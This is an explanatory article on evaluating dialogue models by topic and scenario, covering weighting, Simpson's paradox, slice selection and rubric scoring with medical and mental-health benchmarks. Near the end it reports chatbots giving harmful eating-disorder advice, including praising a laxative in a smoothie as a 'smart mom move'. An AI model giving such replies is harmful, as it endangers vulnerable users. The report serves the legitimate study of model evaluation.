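# Per-topic and per-scenario evaluation of dialogue model helpfulness and fairness

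## What a breakdown by topic and scenario measures

A dialogue model is a computer program that replies to messages in ordinary language, taking into account the earlier conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Evaluators test a model by having it answer a set of messages or whole conversations, called a test set, and then grading the answers. The model's score is the average grade. If graders find 700 of 1,000 answers helpful, the model scores 70%.

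That 70% is an aggregate score, the average over the whole test set. A model that scores 70% overall might score 90% on cooking and 40% on immigration, and a reader couldn't tell from the average. Evaluators therefore score slices of the test set separately. A slice can be any subset of the conversations, such as every question in Portuguese or every conversation with a user over 60.

Evaluation results can be grouped by topic or by scenario. A topic is what a conversation is about, such as cooking, tax law or immigration. A scenario is a kind of situation or task with its own standard of success. Tutoring succeeds if the pupil can do the next problem alone, while handling a refund succeeds if the right customer gets the right amount. The same topic can come up in different scenarios. For example, a question about tax law may come from a student revising for an exam or from a shopkeeper who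 has to file a return by Friday.

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring and reporting performance separately for each slice. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, apply the term to groups of people, but the method works equally well for topics and scenarios. Their illustration is a test with 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong has an accuracy of 90%, and it is useless to group B. The arithmetic behind this is a weighted average:

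aggregate score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here s is the score on a slice and w is that slice's share of the test, so the example comes to 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%. A slice with a tenth of the weight can lower the total by at most ten points. Evaluators choose the weights when they choose the topics.

### Four things that can differ between slices

A gap between two slices of an evaluation can come from the topic, the kind of task, the user, or the judge, and each source indicates a different kind of unfairness.

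Suppose a model answers questions about French employment law well and questions about Senegalese employment law badly. It may give the same answer to anyone who asks the same question, but workers in Dakar still get worse help than workers in Lyon because their questions are about Senegalese law. A breakdown by topic can reveal this unequal coverage.

A model's helpfulness can also vary by task within a single topic. A model may explain the rules of a housing benefit correctly but do a poor job of taking someone through the claim form. That weakness mostly hurts people who can't pay an adviser to help them, and only a breakdown by scenario will show it.

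Differences by user are closest to what people usually call discrimination, where two people ask for the same thing and one gets a worse answer, perhaps because of a name, a dialect or a few spelling mistakes. They are also the easiest differences to misread, because groups of users ask for different things. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap fell to about 3 points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and was about 4 points after further controls for model, use case and country. Some of the raw gap therefore came from differences in tasks. The rest need not be unequal treatment either, since experienced users may write better requests, and users who got poor results may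 have left.

A score also depends on who the graders are. If most of them are young, a model that suits young people will score higher than it would with the general public, and the score will be unfair because it gives young people's preferences too much weight. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to pairs of anonymous models and picked the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Because the participants chose their own topics and judged their own conversations, an age difference may reflect what older people ask, how the models answer them, or what they like in an answer. To tell which, an evaluator has to hold the other two constant.

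### Helpfulness has no single definition

Grading a model on each topic or scenario requires a definition of the quality being graded, and helpfulness has several. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) notes that the concept "lacks a standardized definition" and cites one from Askell and colleagues in 2021, under which a general assistant is helpful if it makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question. That standard is easy to meet, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) sets a higher one by requiring that the answer actually help the user reach a goal. A correct answer can fail this standard by being incomplete, too wordy, or aimed at something the user did not want.

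When an evaluator scores one slice on one scale and another slice on a different scale, the gap between the slices may reflect only the difference between the scales. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) gives its top mark, 4, to a response that fully satisfies the request by answering directly, following the important instructions and leaving out irrelevant matter. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), whose scale is meant for users in distress, gives its top mark, 5, to a response that combines emotional validation with specific and realistic guidance. Suppose a panicked student asks at midnight how to get through three chapters before a morning exam. Both scales are reasonable, but a bare hour-by-hour timetable could earn full marks only on the first, because it offers no emotional validation.

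This looseness is widespread. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are published tests for language models. It distinguishes the phenomenon a test is meant to measure, the task used to measure it, and the metric that scores the task. For a customer-service model, the phenomenon might be helpfulness, the task answering 500 refund complaints, and the metric the share of answers that graders accept. About 78% of the benchmarks defined their phenomenon, and the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested.

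### How the conversation is run and rated

Even when the definition is settled, the result depends on the evaluation procedure. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* by testing the same models with five procedures. They compared BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three variants: one allowed to give very short replies, one that was much smaller, and one of the same size without the final training on dialogue. Each side spoke six times per conversation.

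In one procedure, paid workers chatted and chose between two models' replies after every message. In two others, they read a pair of finished conversations and picked the better speaker. One of these used conversations between a person and a model, and the other used conversations between a model and itself. In the last two, workers chatted with a single model, marked each reply, and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. For these two, the researchers calculated how often one model would score higher than the other. The table gives BlenderBot's win rate on which partner workers would prefer for a long conversation.

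| BlenderBot against | Choosing after each reply | Reading two human–model chats | Reading two self-chats | Marking one model's replies | Rating one model at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with short replies | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Much smaller version | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Model without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

No procedure gave the widest margin every time. Smith and colleagues suggest this is because some flaws are easier to notice under one procedure than another. A reply that ignores the last message is obvious to the person who just wrote that message, but much less so to someone skimming a transcript afterwards. A difference in length is easy to see when two texts are side by side, but hard to notice when a worker sees only one. Final ratings also tracked the later replies more closely than the early ones, which looks like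 a bias toward what the worker had read last.

Part of the 93% comes from the counting method, which credits a whole conversation to the model that won more of its turns. Counting the same replies one by one gives 82%. The study also covers only three pairs of models, with at most a few hundred ratings per comparison, so its explanations remain guesses.

BlenderBot is old, but later work with much stronger models has found the same sensitivity. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested two models from 2024 on exam questions directly, then had people work through the same questions by chatting with them. The stronger model's lead shrank from 25 percentage points to between 5 and 9. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) found that models given a written medical case identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, while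 people consulting the same models about the same cases did so less than 34.5% of the time.

Conversation length also has an effect. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes from Compar:IA, a French site where visitors compare two models. When people voted after one exchange, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 30% higher odds of winning. After two or more exchanges, the odds were 7% higher. These are correlations, and people who keep talking may differ from people who stop. Still, *TurnWise* (2026) treats skill in long conversations as a separate ability, and measures it by comparing a model's reply at the end of a conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single message. If recipes come as single questions and immigration cases as long exchanges, a gap between the two topics may reflect the length of the conversations rather than their subject.

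### When the average and the slices disagree

A breakdown can also contradict the aggregate score. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, but one gets a larger share of hard questions.

| | Hard questions | Easy questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 of 800 helpful (50%) | 180 of 200 helpful (90%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) |
| Model B | 90 of 200 helpful (45%) | 680 of 800 helpful (85%) | 770 of 1,000 (77%) |

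Model A scores 5 points higher than model B on both hard and easy questions, but 19 points lower overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If model B had the same mix of questions as model A, with 80% hard questions, it would score 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 85% = 53%, which is 5 points below A's 58%. B's easier mix adds 24 points, raising its score to 77%.

The reversal cannot happen when both models answer the same questions and the evaluator weights the slices identically for both, because a model that leads in every slice then leads in any average of them. It happens only if the models face different mixes of questions and the slices differ enough in difficulty. Here the share of easy questions differs by 60 percentage points, and both models score 40 points higher on easy questions than on hard ones. The difference in mix therefore creates a gap of 24 points (0.6 × 40) in the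 overall scores, far more than A's 5-point lead in each slice.

Logs of real use often meet the first condition, because people choose a model to suit the task. Anthropic found that users of its chat service chose Opus, its most capable class of model, for 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors' tasks. If people send the strongest model the tasks most likely to fail, those tasks will lower its overall success rate.

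AI coding agents offer an example, since there is a public record of whether their proposed code changes were accepted or rejected. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that project maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes and 66.1% of new features, so an agent that mostly writes documentation has an advantage in overall acceptance rate. Devin had a lower overall acceptance rate than OpenAI's Codex (61.6% versus 77.9%) but a higher one for writing tests (64.7% versus 59.6%), although the difference on tests did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance.

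*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller reversal. Across 33,596 code changes by five agents, maintainers accepted 53.8% of those with a co-author label, which usually marks a human contributor, and 79.8% of the rest. Yet for four of the five agents, maintainers accepted labelled changes more often, by 41 percentage points for GitHub Copilot and 34 for Devin. The pooled result was reversed because Codex, which had a high acceptance rate, produced most of the unlabelled changes. The breakdown by agent was also misleading. Comparing changes within the same software project reduced Devin's gap to under 2 points. Also excluding changes that consisted of a single edit reduced Copilot's gap to about 5 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but left only 38 unlabelled Copilot changes.

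Sometimes a harm cancels out in the average. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines what happens to a model's other biases when developers train it to be fairer on one attribute. The results pooled over all contexts showed no damage, but those for ambiguous contexts alone showed significant deterioration on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

Which figure to trust depends on the question being asked. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) treats this choice as a second paradox, distinct from the reversal itself. A company that wants to know how many of last month's customers got help needs the aggregate. Someone choosing between models A and B for the same work is better served by the slices, provided they are defined by something fixed before the model answered, such as the topic or difficulty of the question. Slicing by conversation length is riskier because a bad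 answer can itself make a conversation longer, so comparing only long conversations may leave out part of the harm the model did.

Full reversals are probably uncommon on fixed test sets. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, re-examined the top ten entries on a standard set of 500 programming problems, giving each software project equal weight. Of the 45 possible pairs, one was sensitive to the change in weights, 5 had a clear winner, and 39 were too close to call. Reweighting also requires every model to have answered at least one question in every slice that is given weight. If model B was never asked about immigration, no choice of weights will show how it compares with model A on that topic.

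## Choosing the topics and scenarios

A test can only reveal a gap on a topic it covers, so evaluators have to decide which topics and scenarios to include. There are four main ways to do this: drawing up a grid by hand, filling in question templates from a reference work, sorting real conversations into groups, and using a program to search for questions that the model answers badly.

### Grids drawn up by designers

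To make a grid, designers list the situations a model might face along one side and the qualities they want along the other, then test as many of the boxes as they can. The best-known example is HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*), which a Stanford team released in November 2022 (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). It crossed 16 core scenarios with seven kinds of measurement, including accuracy, fairness, toxicity and efficiency. A scenario in HELM is a combination of task, domain and language, such as summarising news articles in English. The team filled 98 of the grid's 112 boxes.

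Before HELM, developers picked their own tests, and the average model had results for only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, even counting results from many separate papers. The original papers for Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic had no tests in common. HELM raised coverage to 96.0% by running 30 models under the same conditions.

The grid also showed weaknesses that an average would hide. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate of the 30 models across the core scenarios, but it scored 40.8% at deciding which studies belong in a systematic review, while several other models scored 97.5%.

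The same test conditions may not suit every model. Meta's OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, when each possible answer came in a separate prompt, but only 30.2%, close to guessing, when all the answers came in one prompt. The best layout differed between models, so a low score on a slice may partly reflect formatting.

A grid contains only what its designers thought of and had the resources to build. Nine of HELM's 16 core scenarios were question answering, and all 16 were in English. By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly wrote in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). A grid does make gaps easy to see, and Liang and colleagues listed HELM's gaps themselves.

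The models HELM first tested are now outdated, but by 2025 the Stanford team was running several leaderboards under the HELM name. MedHELM covers medical tasks. HELM Capabilities cut the general test to five scenarios, one of which uses requests from real chatbot users. Other evaluators have built narrower grids, including one, described in a later section, that crosses political topics with tasks.

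### Templates filled from a reference work

A template is a question with a blank in it, such as "How do I register a business in ___?" An evaluator can fill the blank with each country's name to get one question per country. CheckList, a testing method from 2020, generates test questions this way.

Every slice uses the same wording, so phrasing cannot explain a gap between Norway and Niger. Small countries get as many questions as large ones, unlike in a sample of real conversations. Grading is easy if the reference work also contains the answers.

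The weakness of template questions is that real users didn't write them. A real user might write three rambling sentences about a food stall and a cousin's permit, and a model that does well on the template may do badly on that message. Any flaw in the template also recurs in every slice. Filling in the blank can change the difficulty too. "What is the capital of ___?" is simple for France but awkward for Bolivia, which has its constitutional capital in Sucre and its government in La Paz. If the reference work has little information about a country, the test will also have little about it. The section on fairness metrics works through a set of country templates in detail.

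### Groups found in real conversations

Companies that run chatbots can see what people ask. In October 2026 OpenAI published figures drawn from a million ChatGPT messages a month, all from adults on individual plans. A language model gave each message one of 23 labels, which OpenAI grouped into seven topics. No person read the messages. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined the figures and found large changes in two years.

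| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data* that looking for information accounts for about another fifth, roughly the same share as writing. The share of work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2%.

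People use Claude differently. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what they produced. Explanations were the most common output at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI labels single messages by the kind of request and Anthropic labels whole conversations by their output.

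Popular benchmarks cover a different mix of topics from either service. HELM's core tasks were question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and other kinds of text classification. They did not include practical guidance, now the largest topic on ChatGPT. More recent research still relies on exam-like material. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied four main benchmarks: competition maths, data-science programming, exam questions across many subjects, and real conversations. The maths and programming benchmarks cover subjects that together make up less than 5% of ChatGPT messages.

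Coding tests are still useful, because OpenAI's sample leaves out business accounts and its coding agent, Codex, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) comes with a warning that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. But a programming benchmark reveals little about how well a model helps people at home.

A fixed list of labels puts new kinds of requests under "other". Clustering avoids this by drawing the topics from the conversations themselves. A program writes a short description of each conversation, converts the descriptions into lists of numbers so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups the conversations whose numbers are close. Anthropic's internal system, Clio, uses Claude to arrange conversations into a tree of topics. Such methods matter because people use dialogue models for many different tasks. The ten most common tasks made up only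 19% of traffic on Claude's chat service in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A test limited to those ten tasks would miss about four-fifths of that traffic.

The sampling date also affects the mix of topics. Anthropic found that personal conversations rose from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A test set sampled on a Tuesday in May would have too few tax questions and personal conversations.

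Logs also omit the requests people chose not to make, and no sampling method can fix this. If a chatbot gives poor answers in Wolof, Wolof speakers may stop using it, and requests in Wolof will then become rarer in the logs because the model handles them badly.

### How the mix of topics picks the winner

The choice of topics can decide which model comes first. Suppose model A scores 90 on coding and 60 on everyday help, while model B scores 70 and 75. If coding makes up a share w of the test, the overall scores are:

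A = 90w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 30w

B = 70w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 5w

The two models tie when 35w = 15, so w = 3/7, or about 43%. Model B wins below that share of coding and model A wins above it.

| Share of coding in the test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6%, as in ChatGPT's technical messages | 61.4 | 74.8 |
| One sixth, as in Claude's technical conversations | 65.0 | 74.2 |
| 3/7 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
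| One half | 75.0 | 72.5 |

A company could build a test that is half coding and truthfully report that model A scores higher on it, even though model B would do better on the mix of requests that either chat service receives. Sites where people vote for the better answer have the same problem, because the voters' interests determine the mix of requests.

Weighting topics by how often people ask about them is a sensible default, but it can hide failures on rare, serious topics. If 0.5% of messages are about suicidal thoughts, a model that fails every one of them loses only half a percentage point. Equal weights are also flawed because they depend on how the topics are divided. An equal average of HELM's core scenarios would give question answering 9/16 of the total weight because nine of the 16 scenarios test it. Publishing the score for each slice lets readers apply their own weights.

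### One label or several

Many conversations belong to more than one topic. A mother who asks whether her son can see a doctor while his visa is pending is asking about both health and immigration. An evaluator can give the conversation one label (exclusive labelling) or both (overlapping labelling), and the choice changes the results.

For example, a model might be tested on 100 conversations. It helps in 30 of the 40 that are only about immigration, 30 of the 40 that are only about health, and just 5 of the 20 that are about both. Its overall score is 65%.

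With overlapping labels, each topic has 60 conversations and 35 successes, a score of 58%. Because the 20 mixed conversations count twice, both topics score below the overall score, and the weighted average from the previous section no longer works. With exclusive labels, the weighted average works again, but suppose the labeller files all the mixed conversations under health. Health then scores 58% and immigration 75%, so the model seems fine on immigration even though it fails most immigrants who ask about health care. Only a separate slice for the mixed conversations shows that the model scores 25% on them.

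Real figures vary just as much with the counting method. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that Americans agreed to share between July 2025 and June 2026. When a language model assigned each conversation one main subject, 10.2% were about health. The share was 22% when the researchers counted every conversation about health, including emotional support. Emotional support makes up only about a fifth of that larger group, so it doesn't explain most of the difference, which presumably comes from conversations that covered health alongside another subject.

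OpenAI's labels also mix scenarios, such as "writing", with topics, such as "health and fitness". A request to draft a letter to a hospital would probably count as writing, so an evaluator cannot use the health label to find every message about health.

### Fine slices and coarse slices

Narrow topics are more informative, because a single score for "maths" would not show a teacher which kinds of question a model does better on. Zeng and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, on a competition maths benchmark. It correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to work out geometric relationships.

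Dividing a test into more topics or scenarios leaves fewer questions in each. A test of 1,000 questions has 100 per topic if there are ten topics, but only 10 per topic if there are a hundred. With 10 questions, one answer changes a topic's score by ten percentage points.

Even a very large sample can be too small to divide by both topic and country. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) describes data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, or about 16,500 combinations. One month's sample contains about 322,000 work messages, which would be about 20 per combination if spread evenly. OpenAI withholds any figure based on 100 or fewer messages, as Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, so most combinations would be blank. Pooling several months would fill some of them but would make changes over time harder to see.

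### Searching for weak spots

EvalTree is meant to avoid the choice between fine and coarse slices by letting their size vary. A language model first describes the skill that each test question requires. The program converts the descriptions into numbers, splits the questions into clusters, and keeps splitting the clusters until it has a tree with the whole test at the top and single questions at the bottom. A language model names each branch.

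The program then works down from the top, looking for branches where the score is significantly below a threshold the evaluator sets. If a branch is weak and all its larger sub-branches are weak too, the program reports it and stops there. Otherwise it goes further down. For example, if a model does badly on algebra overall, but well on basic arithmetic within it and badly on abstract algebra, the program skips "algebra" and reports "abstract algebra". It ignores branches with too few questions, and the weaknesses it reports never overlap.

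Testing hundreds of branches will turn up a few that look weak by chance, and EvalTree does not correct for this. Zeng and colleagues did check the reported weaknesses on held-out questions, and the model's scores were generally below the threshold there too. On the maths benchmark, extra training data aimed at these weaknesses raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematics in general.

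A model's poor results on a branch may reflect the graders more than the model. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers, and ranked 64 models on each branch. On a branch about sensitive communication, two small models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the requests there were toxic, and voters tended to prefer a model that complied over one that refused.

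EvalTree can only find weaknesses that existing questions reveal. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft that writes new questions. The paper uses it to test meeting assistants, which answer questions about a meeting's transcript. One language model, the planner, chooses a skill to test, such as remembering who said what or listing every decision. A second model writes a natural question that requires the skill. The assistant answers, and an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) scores the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. A score of 3 or lower on either counts as a failure. The planner uses the results to choose the next skills to test, for up to 200 questions per transcript.

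To decide where to look next, the planner gets a priority score for each skill:

priority = r + √(ln N / n)

Here r is the share of questions on that skill that have exposed a failure, with near misses counting half, n is the number of questions asked about the skill, and N is the total number asked. After 100 questions, a skill with 40 questions and a failure rate of 10% has a priority of 0.44. A skill with 5 questions and no failures has a priority of 0.96, because five questions are too few to rule out a weakness. The formula mattered less than the planner. On five transcripts, 7.1% of the full system's questions exposed failures, compared with 6.2% without the priority scores, a difference that could be due to chance. With skills chosen at random instead of by the planner, the rate was 2.9%.

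The search found 1,047 failures across 20 transcripts and three OpenAI models. Khairy and colleagues put the same questions to two more models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3, and found that all five models failed on 124 of them (11.8%). The most common failure was overconfident paraphrase, where the assistant turns a tentative remark into a firm one.

Results also differed by type of meeting. The table shows the figures for GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three models. A severe failure is a mark of 1 or 2, and the last column is the product of the first two.

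| Type of meeting | Questions that exposed a failure | Share of failures that were severe | Severe failures per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product design | 7.0% | 22% | 1.5 |
| Academic research | 5.8% | 23% | 1.3 |
| Parliamentary | 3.4% | 41% | 1.4 |

Parliamentary transcripts had the fewest failures but the highest share of severe ones, and the same was true for the other two models. As the last column shows, severe failures were about equally common in all three types of meeting. The share was higher in parliamentary sessions because they had fewer mild failures, so it does not suggest that assistants are more dangerous there. For the two weaker models, severe failures were more common in product design meetings than in parliamentary ones.

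The system searched for hard questions, so these percentages don't estimate how often an assistant fails in ordinary use. The collection is also biased against GPT-4.1-mini, which failed 76.4% of the 1,047 questions, while GPT-5.2-chat failed 32.4%. About half the questions were included because GPT-4.1-mini had failed them. Searching for low marks also turns up the judge's mistakes. In a check against ratings from another company's model, about 15% of the answers that the judge marked as failures were acceptable.

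## Scoring helpfulness within a scenario

There are four common ways to score a response. People can rate it, as paid workers did with BlenderBot. Experts can write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the customer when the money will arrive", and graders can tick the criteria that the response meets. If the task has a checkable result, a program can check it, for example by testing whether the right customer got the right refund. An LLM judge can also grade the response, with or without a rubric.

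Evaluators often combine these methods because each one misses something. A program that checks refunds would pass a model that paid the right amount but insulted the customer. A rubric gives no credit for good advice that its author didn't think of. Some evaluators use simpler scales, such as the three-part helpfulness labels in the section on fairness metrics, or score a conversation by how well it meets a simulated user's needs.

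### Why 60 in health and 90 in coding can't be compared

Scales may differ between topics, so a score of 60 in health and 90 in coding doesn't mean that a model is worse at health. Scoring methods differ even among medical tests. *InclusionMed* (2026) compares 22 models on five medical benchmarks and reports every score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
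| HealthBench Professional | 525 conversations with clinicians | Each criterion met, with an adjustment for length |
| PhysicianBench | 100 jobs in electronic patient records | Passing every checkpoint in the case |
| ALE-CLI (health part) | 22 computing tasks in medical research | Partial credit |
| CHI-Bench | 75 administrative cases | Passing both a program's checks and a rubric |
| InclusionMed-DxFiles | 312 diagnoses | The right main diagnosis and no unsupported diagnostic claims |

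PhysicianBench has 670 checkpoints, or about seven per case. If a model passed 90% of checkpoints and its failures were random, it would complete only 0.9⁷ = 48% of the cases. It would therefore score 90 with partial credit and 48 without it.

In one of the main breakdowns in *InclusionMed*, models consistently scored lower on work for healthcare administrators than on work for clinicians and medical researchers. But the administrators' score comes from CHI-Bench alone, which gives no partial credit, while the other score averages four benchmarks, two of which give it. A model equally good at both kinds of work could still get different scores.

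Ranks are safer to compare, because all models in a benchmark are scored on the same metric. GPT-6 Luna ranked eighth of 22 in reasoning but twentieth in agency (carrying out tasks and producing finished work), which is good evidence that it is relatively weak in agency, even if the two scales differ in meaning. To judge whether the model is good enough for either job, an evaluator needs a reference point beyond rank, such as a competent person's score on the same test.

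### HealthBench and rubrics written by doctors

HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with 262 physicians involved. The language model GPT-4.1 grades the answers against the criteria.

Rubrics can give more points to the criteria that matter most. For example, if a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever, a doctor might write four criteria for the answer and give more points to the most important ones.

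| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent medical care | +5 | Yes |
| Explains the signs of dehydration | +3 | No |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −6 | Yes |

A simple score divides the points earned by the most that an answer could earn:

(5 + 2 − 6) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 1/10 = 10%

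Without the aspirin, the same answer would score 70%. An answer that recommended aspirin and met no other criterion would score −60%. On HealthBench Professional, the benchmark's successor, evaluators limit only the final average to the reporting range, so negative scores count in full toward it.

Scores depend heavily on which conversations and criteria are included. OpenAI reported results for all of HealthBench, for a subset of challenging conversations called Hard, and for a subset called Consensus, which at least two physicians had validated.

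| Model | Whole benchmark | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 64.1 | 40.3 | 96.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4o trailed GPT-5-thinking by 46 points on the health benchmark's Hard subset and by 7 on its Consensus subset. A company could therefore describe GPT-4o as nearly perfect or as useless on health, depending on which subset it cited.

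Those models are now old, and HealthBench no longer separates the best current models well. *InclusionMed* tested eight models on it in 2026, found too little difference between them, and replaced it with HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI released that test alongside a chatbot for medical staff and reported that GPT-5.4 beat physicians on it, even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access.

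By November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest overall score across the five *InclusionMed* benchmarks, at 49.1, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both at 48.9. On HealthBench Professional, each of the ten top-ranked models did better at patient communication than at clinical decisions. They also had higher median scores for assessment and diagnosis than for planning and carrying out treatment. These gaps may reflect real weaknesses, but each case has its own rubric, so the doctors who wrote the rubrics may also have set stricter criteria for decisions than for communication.

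### How doctors score on a doctors' rubric

ClinConsensus, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria. As a reference point, they asked physicians, most of them residents, to answer 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers. The doctors met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 AI models, graded by GPT-5.1, averaged between 39.6% and 52.1%.

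A score of 45% on this test is therefore above the doctors' average, but this doesn't mean the models are better doctors. A good four-sentence answer will miss most of a list of 30 points, and a long answer has more chances to meet them. The cases are also harder than a typical consultation, because the team removed those on which three earlier models had scored above 50%.

Zheng and colleagues worried that an average gives too much credit for scattered correct points, so they added a coverage score. An answer gets nothing unless it meets at least 10 criteria, roughly the doctors' average. Above that, its score rises in equal steps:

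coverage = (criteria met − 9) / 21

An answer that meets 9 criteria scores 0%, one that meets 15 scores 28.6%, and one that meets all 30 scores 100%. Comparing two imaginary models shows an odd side effect of this formula.

| | Criteria met | Average share met | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 15 in every case | 50% | 28.6% |
| Uneven model | 24 in half the cases, 6 in the rest | 50% | 35.7% |

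The uneven model gets the higher score even though it fails half the patients, because a model loses no points when it falls from 9 criteria to 6 but gains points for every criterion above 9. Zheng and colleagues also report that coverage scores were 19 to 22 points below average scores for every model, and call this a persistent gap in the models' coverage. Much of the gap comes from how the scores are calculated, since the steady model above has a gap of 21 points.

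### Supportive answers and useful answers

A single helpfulness score can also hide differences between qualities. Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support*, tested seven public chatbots with a fictional person who was worried about drinking. They sent each chatbot 25 messages based on Reddit posts over seven days, and four clinicians rated the transcripts. Empathy got the highest average, 4.6 out of 5, and quality of information the lowest, 2.7. Every chatbot gave at least one piece of advice that was inappropriate, overstated or inaccurate.

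A chatbot with those two marks would average about 3.7, which sounds acceptable but doesn't show whether it gives the correct information needed by someone asking if it is safe to stop drinking suddenly. The study used only one fictional person, so other drinkers might get better or worse advice. It found no significant difference between general chatbots and those built for behavioural health, but seven chatbots are too few to rule out a difference.

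In May 2026 mpathic, a Seattle company that tests AI models for risky behaviour, released results on suicide risk and eating disorders. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. Clinicians also scored how well each of six models detected the risk, interpreted it and responded, using a system that gave more weight to the most dangerous situations.

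In the suicide conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score, while GPT-5.2 was the best at avoiding harmful replies. The technology news site GeekWire reported that evaluators found GPT-5.2 not always proactive enough. On eating disorders, GPT-5.2 was strong on supportive behaviour but the most likely to give harmful or risky information. An evaluator who tested harm avoidance only on suicide would have ranked GPT-5.2 first and missed its problem with eating disorders.

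mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026) reports that all the models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide. In one conversation, a user mentioned adding a laxative to a protein smoothie, and the model called it a "smart mom move". Part of the gap may come from how subtle the signs of risk were, since the models handled explicit signs better and people often present an eating disorder as dieting or discipline. Comparing suicide and eating disorder cases that are equally subtle would separate this effect from that of the topic. mpathic's announcement gives rankings without scores, and its clients include AI companies whose models it may test.

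*K-Bench*, a later study by Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026), tested 33 newer models in 125 configurations, which varied the instructions and the amount of reasoning. Each configuration had 200 conversations with a simulated patient. The average score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement and 79.9 for risk exploration, which means asking what a clinician would need to know about the danger. Risk exploration scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Even many low-ranked configurations scored near the maximum for supportive conversation.

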